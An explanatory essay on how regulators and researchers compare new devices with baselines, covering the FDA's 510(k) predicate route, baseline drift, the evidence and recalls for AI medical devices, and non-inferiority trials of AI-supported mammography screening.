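OpenAI scored Auto-review by how often it agreed with decisions that users had already made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on past decisions when it reviews medical devices. A manufacturer can usually sell a new device after showing that it is as safe and effective as a baseline device already on the market, called the predicate. Once the FDA clears the new device, other manufacturers can use it as the predicate for theirs.

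This route to market is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify FDA at least 90 days before they start selling. In 1976 Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes toothbrushes, class II includes infusion pumps, and class III contains the highest-risk devices and new kinds of device that FDA has not yet classified. Most devices that go through 510(k) today are in class II.

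### How FDA compares two devices

The manufacturer first chooses a predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. According to FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the predicate may be a device sold before the 1976 law, one that FDA has moved down from class III, or one cleared through 510(k). A device is not eligible if FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. A device that its maker withdrew voluntarily is still eligible, even if the maker did so because the device was injuring patients.

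The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. FDA gives the example of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue. Marketing it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would be a new intended use, because that treatment requires a much more extensive pattern of scars and carries its own risks.

FDA then compares the materials, design, energy source and other features. If they are the same, it clears the device. If they differ, it considers whether the differences raise safety questions that did not apply to the predicate. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this test when the predicate is a mechanical cutter, because heat from the laser might harm the embryo.

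If the difference raises no new questions, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. FDA begins with descriptions and laboratory tests, and requests studies in patients only if those are not enough. In 2014 its main device office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions.

Two other routes do not depend on a predicate. Premarket approval, the usual route for class III, requires evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right. De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, also requires evidence about the device itself. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, however, the device can serve as a predicate, so later manufacturers can use 510(k).

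### Equivalent to what?

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to review the 510(k) route. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that clearance does not establish that a device is safe or effective. The original predicates were devices on the market before 1976. Expert panels had sorted these by type into risk classes, but nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices.

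Equivalence limits the difference in harm between two devices, but not the amount of harm they cause. A new pump and its predicate are equivalent if each fails in 1 patient in 1,000, and also if each fails in 1 patient in 10.

The committee found that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as a device only had to be equivalent to any previously cleared device. It recommended that Congress eventually replace the route for class II devices. But it did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it accepted that long use in hospitals gives some confidence in the older devices. It complained that the available data were too poor to support a firm conclusion either way.

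FDA decided to keep the 510(k) route. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, responded that the agency did not think the route should be eliminated but was open to improving it. In December 2011 FDA published draft guidance on judging equivalence. *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (FDAnews, 2011) reported that the guidance appeared to settle concerns about the route's future.

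In the final version of that guidance, FDA's main argument for relying on predicates is that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, because FDA has already determined which controls give reasonable assurance of both for the predicate's class. FDA also demands more evidence as the differences between the new device and its predicate grow. This defence is reasonable for a device type with a long record of safe use, but much weaker when the earlier judgement covered a whole type of device and the particular products used for comparison had performed badly.

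### The ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip

In a metal-on-metal artificial hip, a metal ball fixed to the thigh bone moves against a metal cup fixed to the pelvis. The FDA cleared one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. A copy of the clearance record published by Innolitics, a medical software company, lists another DePuy cup, cleared in 2005, as the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison.

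*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace the implant's predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with), their predicates, and so on. It found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 cup components and 15 different heads and sleeves.

The chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. A new implant could match these hips and still be a bad choice for a patient who could have had a different kind.

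The ASR XL also had three features that no earlier device had combined. DePuy could point to one predicate for the surface, another for the metal-on-metal joint and others for the large head. Comparing each feature separately can't reveal a problem that arises only from the combination.

FDA's 2014 guidance rules out taking the intended use from one earlier device, or predicate, and the technology from another. Manufacturers may still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. FDA says a single predicate should generally be enough to answer its main questions about use and technology, which limits how much a new device can differ from the one it is compared with.

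Registries that follow patients after surgery provided the missing baseline. In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, the Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat operations with the ASR XL. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate of roughly 3% for all hip replacements combined.

Some of the gap may arise because surgeons often chose metal-on-metal hips for younger people who put more strain on an implant, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and began a worldwide recall in August 2010.

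A clinical trial might have exposed the problem before so many people received the implant. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the higher rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. The harm to patients went beyond a second operation. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers, warned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that the implants could release chromium ions into the blood and that some patients would need walkers or wheelchairs.

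Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, which Congress had intended to go through premarket approval. The law let older types use 510(k) until FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for these decisions, but 19 types of class III device could still use 510(k) at the end of 2012. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products in May 2011. FDA required premarket approval for these hips in 2016.

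This implant's history shows that a long series of accepted comparisons can end in a device with four times the usual rate of repeat operations. The researchers chose the implant because it had failed, so its history can't show how often the 510(k) process clears bad devices.

### The arithmetic of baseline drift

Even a chain that begins with a good device can end with a bad one. Suppose each new device may cause slightly more harm than its predicate and still count as equivalent. If the permitted increase is d and the first device causes harm at a rate H₀, the rate after n generations can be as high as

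Hₙ = H₀ × (1 + d)ⁿ

With d = 5% and ten generations, the multiplier is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, so harm can rise by 63% even though no single step raises it by more than 5%. This worsening of the standard is called baseline drift. The table starts from an invented rate of 30 repeat operations per 1,000 patients.

| Generations | Highest permitted rate, compared with the last device | Increase over the original | Highest permitted rate, compared with the original device |
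|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 per 1,000 | 5% | 31.5 per 1,000 |
| 5 | 38.3 per 1,000 | 28% | 31.5 per 1,000 |
| 7 | 42.2 per 1,000 | 41% | 31.5 per 1,000 |
| 10 | 48.9 per 1,000 | 63% | 31.5 per 1,000 |

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the chains of comparisons behind 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. These counts are too low because many of the older records did not identify the earlier device used for comparison.

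The law requires the new device to be as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, with no 5% allowance. But every study has a limit to how small a difference it can reliably detect. A trial would need about 208,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 31.5 repeat operations per 1,000 from 30, at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial comparing the tenth device with the original would need only about 1,700 in each group, because the accumulated difference is much larger. Drift can therefore go unnoticed at every step and still be fairly easy to find by comparing the latest device with the original.

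Clinical trials often state how much worse a new method can be and still count as no worse, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. Even with a stated margin, methods can get gradually worse if each one is compared with the one before it. The same could happen among AI developers under the EU's rule on "similarly safe" models.

The formula gives the worst case, in which every manufacturer uses the whole allowance. Engineers usually try to improve a device, and if each generation cut harm by 5%, ten generations would reduce it by 40%. Comparison with a predicate permits either outcome, so only data on the devices themselves can show which occurred.

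### What AI devices are compared with

Most AI devices take the same route. RAPS (2025) reported that 877 of the 903 devices on FDA's list in August 2024 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

The predicate of an AI device, the earlier device it is compared with, need not use AI. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they examined, cleared from 2019 to 2021, had a direct predicate without AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) identified 141 different predicates for AI devices authorized in 2024, and 50 of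 those predicates had no AI.

The medical task can also change along the chain. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) mapped the predicates of 98 radiology devices that detect, diagnose or prioritise possible disease. They found no mismatch in function among 73. The other 25, all diagnostic aids, descended from two De Novo devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures.

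The fracture detector, OsteoDetect, was the direct predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara became the most common predicate among later devices in its group. The maker of another program, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, claimed it was equivalent to one that looks for breast lesions on ultrasound.

Transpara may still be good at finding breast cancer, but evidence of its accuracy would have to come from tests on mammograms, which FDA can require. A fracture detector has no detection rate for breast cancer, so it can't provide a baseline for Transpara's. In a case like this, the predicate determines which regulatory route a manufacturer may use, but doctors learn almost nothing about the risk from the comparison.

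Chains of predicates for AI devices can also lengthen quickly. The typical predicate in Almarie and colleagues' study had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, ten generations would take about 22 years.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Manufacturers often test AI devices on stored images or records and publish little about the results. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the devices on the FDA's list. For a quarter of the devices, the manufacturer stated that it had done no such study. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

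Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links in FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial a summary left out. The true number of trials is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for such evidence to be common.

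Two studies tested whether devices without clinical evidence have more problems later. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty.

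Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar raw difference among 903 devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. But the right comparison for a device without a study is the same device if it had one, and the two groups differed in other ways. Products combining software and hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

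Ren and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for such differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. This narrows the gap to 1.2 percentage points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may be one reason their estimate is larger. The two studies also drew on largely the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

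Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall software to fix a fault that hurt nobody, while a device that misses tumours may never be recalled because nobody checks for its mistakes. The evidence gives some reason to suspect that clinical studies prevent problems, but it does not establish how many.

### The case for 510(k)

The strongest practical argument for 510(k) is that most new devices are small changes to old ones. A catheter with a slightly different tip doesn't raise the same doubts as the first catheter, and a full trial of every change would be expensive and might need thousands of patients to detect a trivial difference. The Institute of Medicine agreed that 510(k) is generally cheaper, faster and less burdensome than premarket approval, for both FDA and manufacturers. It could not determine whether 510(k) helps or hinders innovation, because nobody had collected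 the necessary data.

Faster review benefits patients if the new device is better. In 2024 the median review of an AI device took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 through De Novo. Suppose that a new device would cut serious complications from 30 to 24 per 1,000 patients, and that 100,000 people a year have the procedure. The extra 221 days would leave about 60,500 of them with the older device and lead to roughly 360 more complications. If the new device were worse by the same amount, the delay would prevent roughly 360 complications. De Novo reviews take longer partly because the devices are novel, so moving an ordinary device to that route might add fewer than 221 days.

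The example supports quick clearance when there is good reason to expect an improvement, or at least no loss. Long experience with a closely related predicate can provide that reason, but a comparison with a fracture detector can't provide it for a program that reads mammograms.

### Choosing a better reference

One remedy for drift is to keep the reference fixed. Regulators could compare each new hip implant with the same well-studied implant, or with the average result in a national registry, however many devices came in between. The permitted increase in the earlier example would then stay at 5%. Regulators would occasionally need to update the reference as treatment improved, since matching a good implant from 1990 may no longer be good enough.

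*Concerns For 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift* (Davenport, Kuhn and Leiser, 2023) describes FDA's 2018 proposal to move the reference forward by retiring old predicates and promoting modern ones. This would help where newer devices are safer, but it would not reverse drift that has already happened, because the modern predicates would have inherited it.

FDA's September 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, also recommends looking at the predicate's record. It advises manufacturers to prefer a predicate that FDA cleared using well-established methods, that has performed at least as well as expected, and that has no unresolved safety problems or recalls linked to its design. FDA has not put these recommendations into effect, and an FDA plan for 2026 still listed the document as "under construction".

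A predicate needs time on the market to build a good record. Half of the recalled AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study were recalled within 458 days of reaching the market, so many of a predicate's faults have had time to appear after two years of use, but not if it was cleared last month. The recommendation would also have helped little with the ASR XL if its immediate predicate had no recall at the time, because the failures were further back in the chain of predicates.

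Updates to AI software create a second chain of comparisons within a single product. If a manufacturer updates a program every month and each version may cause 1% more harm than the last, harm can rise by 43% in three years. FDA now lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

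Such a plan can prevent drift if it requires every version to meet the same standard as the original, but not if each version only has to match the one before. In 2022, Congress fixed part of the baseline by allowing only the version FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan, to serve as a predicate for other devices. Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

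A third remedy is an absolute performance goal, a minimum level that a device must reach regardless of how well earlier devices performed. IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. It had to meet absolute performance goals because it had no predicate.

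Before the main trial, the company and the FDA agreed on targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). Company founder Michael Abràmoff and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide the correct answers.

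IDx-DR reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2018. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true value could be slightly below the target. A doctor can still estimate from these figures how many cases the system is likely to miss, which would not be possible from a finding of "substantially equivalent" alone.

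Meeting a performance goal still doesn't show whether the system reduces risk for a particular patient. At 87.2% sensitivity, IDx-DR misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. A patient whose baseline is no eye examination is better off with the system, but one who would otherwise have seen a specialist may be worse off if that specialist misses fewer than 13 in 100.

Later systems for the same disease can use IDx-DR as their predicate, so drift could start again from there. FDA can limit this drift through special controls, which are requirements that apply to every device of a given type. If the controls included the original sensitivity and specificity targets, a tenth-generation system would have to meet the same standard as the first.

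## AI reading of mammograms compared with one radiologist or two

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), while the United States usually has one. Two readers generally do better than one, so an AI has to meet a higher standard in Europe than in the United States to be "as good as current practice".

If a scan looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or a biopsy. In Britain, when two readers disagree, a third opinion decides. In Germany, if even one reader finds a scan suspicious, a meeting decides whether to recall the woman. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled.

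### One system and four human baselines

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared an AI system built at Google with decisions that radiologists had already made in ordinary screening. The British scans came from 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The American scans came from 3,097 women at one hospital, of whom 686 had a cancer diagnosed within 27 months.

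| Baseline | AI's specificity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One US radiologist | 5.7 points higher | 9.4 points higher |
| First British reader | 1.2 points higher | No worse (estimate 2.7 points higher) |
| Second British reader | No worse | No worse |
| Joint decision of the British readers | No worse | No worse |

An American hospital could conclude from this study that the AI outperforms its radiologists, but a British hospital, which uses two readers, could conclude only that the AI roughly matches them. "No worse" here means worse by less than 5 percentage points, which is about 21 of the 414 women with cancer.

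The US and British results differ partly because the US sample came from a single centre and contained far more cancer than normal screening does. The British rows show the effect of the baseline more clearly, but still imperfectly, because McKinney and colleagues used separate data to set the AI's threshold for each comparison so that the AI would match or exceed that human standard. They also chose whether to test for "better" or "no worse" based on what seemed attainable on those data.

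The researchers then simulated a British clinic in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. Accuracy stayed about the same as with two people, and the second reader's work fell by 88%. But the simulation used old records, and no radiologist saw the AI's output, so it doesn't show how a clinic's staff would behave once they knew that software was checking their work.

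### How a non-inferiority trial works

"No worse" has a precise meaning in statistics. A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new method is unacceptably worse than the old one, and the data have to rule this out. If Δ is the new method's sensitivity minus the old method's, and M is the margin, the two hypotheses are

H₀: Δ ≤ −M (the new method is worse by the margin or more)

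H₁: Δ > −M (the new method is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

The researchers fix M before the trial. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of values of Δ that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies above −M, they declare the new method non-inferior. If the interval reaches −M, they can't declare it non-inferior, even if the two methods performed almost equally in the trial.

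Here are three invented trials with a margin of 5 points.

| Cancers in each group | Old method finds | New method finds | Difference and 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 (80%) | 158 (79%) | −1 point (−8.9 to +6.9) | Not established |
| 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 790 (79%) | −1 point (−4.5 to +2.5) | Non-inferior |
| 1,000, with exhausted readers | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) | 0 points (−4.0 to +4.0) | Non-inferior |

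The small trial fails only because it includes too few cancers. The last trial passes, but the percentage of cancers found is 10 points lower with its new method than with the old method carried out by rested people.

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline for drug trials, warns that two treatments can look alike because neither works. A finding of "no worse" therefore means little unless the old treatment performed in the trial as it normally does. The guideline uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Researchers need earlier trials in which the old treatment reliably showed its benefit, and they need to run the new trial under similar conditions. The assumption that the old benefit still holds, which statisticians call "constancy", can fail if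 the patients or the standards of care have changed since the earlier trials.

Carelessness also affects the two kinds of trial differently. A company that hopes to prove its product superior has a strong incentive to run a careful study, because missed doses and wrong diagnoses obscure the difference it wants to show. In a non-inferiority trial, obscuring the difference can help the product pass, although errors that add random noise widen the confidence interval and make passing harder.

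Under the guideline, the margin must not exceed the smallest benefit that the old treatment can be relied on to give over a placebo. Otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. In screening, the margin should therefore depend on how much the second radiologist contributes. Suppose one reader finds 75% of cancers and two find 80%. With a margin of 5 points, a new method could lose nearly everything the second reader adds and still count as no worse than two readers. According to the guideline, researchers usually choose a margin smaller than the maximum to preserve a good part of the old treatment's benefit.

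### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, used double reading as its baseline. The AI was Transpara, which the FDA had cleared by comparison with a fracture detector. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening.

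In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, but the researchers told radiologists to turn the marks on only after reading the images themselves.

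The main outcome, interval cancer, took longer to measure. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round, after screening failed to find it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (January 2026).

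| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

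The researchers set a margin of 20% for interval cancers, so the AI group's rate had to be less than 1.20 times the other group's. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, so the trial passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The interval is consistent with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, so the trial doesn't establish that AI lowers the number of interval cancers. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also describes the 12% fall as not significant.

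A weak comparison group does not seem to explain the result. Reading by two radiologists had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives about 70% to 72% for Germany's double-reading programme in earlier years. Most of the 16 radiologists in MASAI each read over 5,000 screening examinations a year. But they knew which group they were reading, because they rolled a die before each session to decide. Knowing the group could have affected how carefully they read. The researchers kept women in their assigned group when the software failed and radiologists read the scans in the usual way, so the results are intention-to-treat estimates.

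The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but the rates above imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the drop would have been much larger. Some of the gap may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have troubled the woman. Doctors call finding the second kind overdiagnosis, which is harmful because it leads to needless treatment.

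Sensitivity can't separate these possibilities. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so a harmless cancer raises it as much as a deadly one. The types of cancer give some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (they had grown into the surrounding tissue), and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind most associated with overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next screening round should help to settle the matter, because if the AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up then in the AI group.

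MASAI did not test a single radiologist without AI, which is the usual American baseline, or two radiologists who both use AI on every scan. A programme with plenty of staff might find even more cancers with two radiologists using AI, so for that programme the Swedish arrangement could save labour but miss some cancers.

### The German study and the radiologists who chose

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, used the same baseline as MASAI but a different design. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could use either ordinary software or an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, which employed some of the researchers. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer.

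The viewer tags scans that look clearly harmless as "normal", and its "safety net" warns radiologists who are about to clear a scan that the AI has rated highly suspicious.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The AI group therefore received easier scans. The AI tagged 59% of them as normal, compared with 53% in the other group. The researchers learned of this while still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

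To address this, the researchers weighted the scans statistically. They based the weights on which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal, and gave the most weight to scans about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | No AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | about 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
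| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | about 16% more |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment doubles the gain in cancers found and reverses the result for recalls. The adjusted figures are more believable than the raw ones, given what is known about the radiologists' habits, and other statistical methods gave similar results. The confidence interval for cancers found runs from 5.7% to 30.8% more, so the AI group met the study's 10% non-inferiority margin and also did better than the comparison group. But weighting corrects only for the factors it includes, so some bias remains if radiologists also chose a viewer because of something they noticed in the images. MASAI needed no such correction because a random number generator assigned the scans.

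PRAIM has the further advantage of covering 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers, while MASAI used 16 radiologists and one make of scanner. But PRAIM gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis, because more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. The detection rate for this form rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. PRAIM had no interval-cancer results yet.

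A British trial called EDITH will test more directly whether software can replace the second of two radiologists. It will include 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026), *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it won't relieve the present shortage of radiologists. The closest existing evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women in which the AI and two radiologists read the same scans. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

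### AI alone, AI with a radiologist, and the truth

McKinney and colleagues compared AI working alone with radiologists, while MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. News reports often treat these comparisons as the same. Software that outperforms radiologists in a study won't necessarily help them in the clinic. Detection software from the 1990s looked promising in early tests, and hospitals bought it, but radiologists who used it in practice did no better than before.

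The difference matters more now that the programs perform so similarly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara was about as accurate on Norwegian scans as other makers' systems. The paper suggests that accuracy may have plateaued and that the remaining problem is how to combine AI with radiologists. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports on a team that tested seventeen ways of combining them. The best balance came from using AI both in place of one reader and as an extra check.

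Both kinds of study check screening results against biopsies and follow-up, which can favour the radiologists. Women without symptoms have a biopsy only if a radiologist was suspicious, so a cancer that the AI noticed but the radiologist missed is recorded as a healthy breast and a false alarm by the AI. McKinney and colleagues found that radiologists' measured sensitivity was extremely high when follow-up was short and dropped sharply when it was long enough to include the next screening.

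Longer follow-up introduces a different error, because some cancers diagnosed two years later weren't visible on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's double-reading group would have been visible. Even an ideal reader would have missed the other 64, so 100% sensitivity is the wrong upper limit for a reader who has only the mammogram.

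### Why experts perform differently in a test

Researchers can measure the expert baseline from past clinical decisions, the control group of a trial, or a reader study, in which radiologists read a prepared set of scans. Reader studies are quick and give every reader the same cases, but the task differs from reading scans in clinical practice.

Screening finds cancer in around 5 to 6 of every 1,000 women screened. A reader study with that proportion would need tens of thousands of scans, so researchers add scans from women with cancer and difficult scans from healthy women. In McKinney and colleagues' reader study, six American radiologists read 500 scans, a quarter of them from women with cancer. The AI outperformed all six. But not all six had specialist training in breast imaging, and McKinney and colleagues accept that specialists might have performed better.

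Specificity can differ widely between a test on difficult cases and a screening programme. In a University of Nottingham test, 552 British readers and an AI program each read 120 difficult cases. Both had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 76%, according to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*. Specificity in the Swedish MASAI trial was 98.5%. Among 1,000 healthy women, a specificity of 76% would mean 240 needless recalls, compared with 15 at the MASAI rate.

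The Nottingham cases were harder than ordinary scans, and the readers, unlike MASAI's radiologists, had no colleague to consult. A reader who knows that the set is full of cancers also has good reason to flag anything doubtful, and no healthy woman has to come back for a biopsy. At work, the same person sees hundreds of normal scans in a row and may stop expecting to find anything. A tie in a reader study is evidence that the AI can interpret difficult images about as well as people can, but a clinic can't use it to predict how many cancers or recalls it will have.

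### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists who see an AI's opinion may follow it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made the advice wrong for 12 of 40 scans. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 82% of scans when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

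These figures compare good advice with bad advice. The most experienced radiologists would grade about 71% of scans correctly with advice that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 80% with advice that is wrong 5% of the time. The experiment had no group without advice, so either figure could be higher or lower than what these radiologists would achieve alone on the same scans. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

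Radiologists sometimes overrule the software. In MASAI, they were told to recall women in the group with the highest risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. They had to reject many incorrect flags to keep false alarms low.

PRAIM's data also contain a hint that the AI's "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among scans with that tag, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, and those in the other group found 25 in 107,164. At the second rate, the AI group would have found about 36, around 16 more than it did. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose their own viewer, so chance or differences between readers could also explain the gap. The safety net, meanwhile, led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the other radiologist might have caught some of those without it.

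## Security controls: phishing training, login checks and warnings

Researchers tested AI reading of mammograms against the radiologists it would assist or replace. Organisations rarely test a security control in this way. A control is any measure that protects computer systems, such as a login check or a training course. Organisations usually check that the control is in place and working, then estimate how much risk remains.

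### How organisations assess a control

The US standards agency NIST asks assessors to determine whether staff have set a control up correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome (*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, SP 800-53A, 2021). NIST warns against treating the assessment as a checklist or a simple pass or fail.

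A company's phishing training can reach every employee, work as designed and meet its target without reducing risk. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many companies send harmless imitations to test their staff. Suppose every employee is enrolled, the training page opens whenever someone clicks, and only 4% clicked last month against a target of 5%. Even so, 4% might have clicked without any training.

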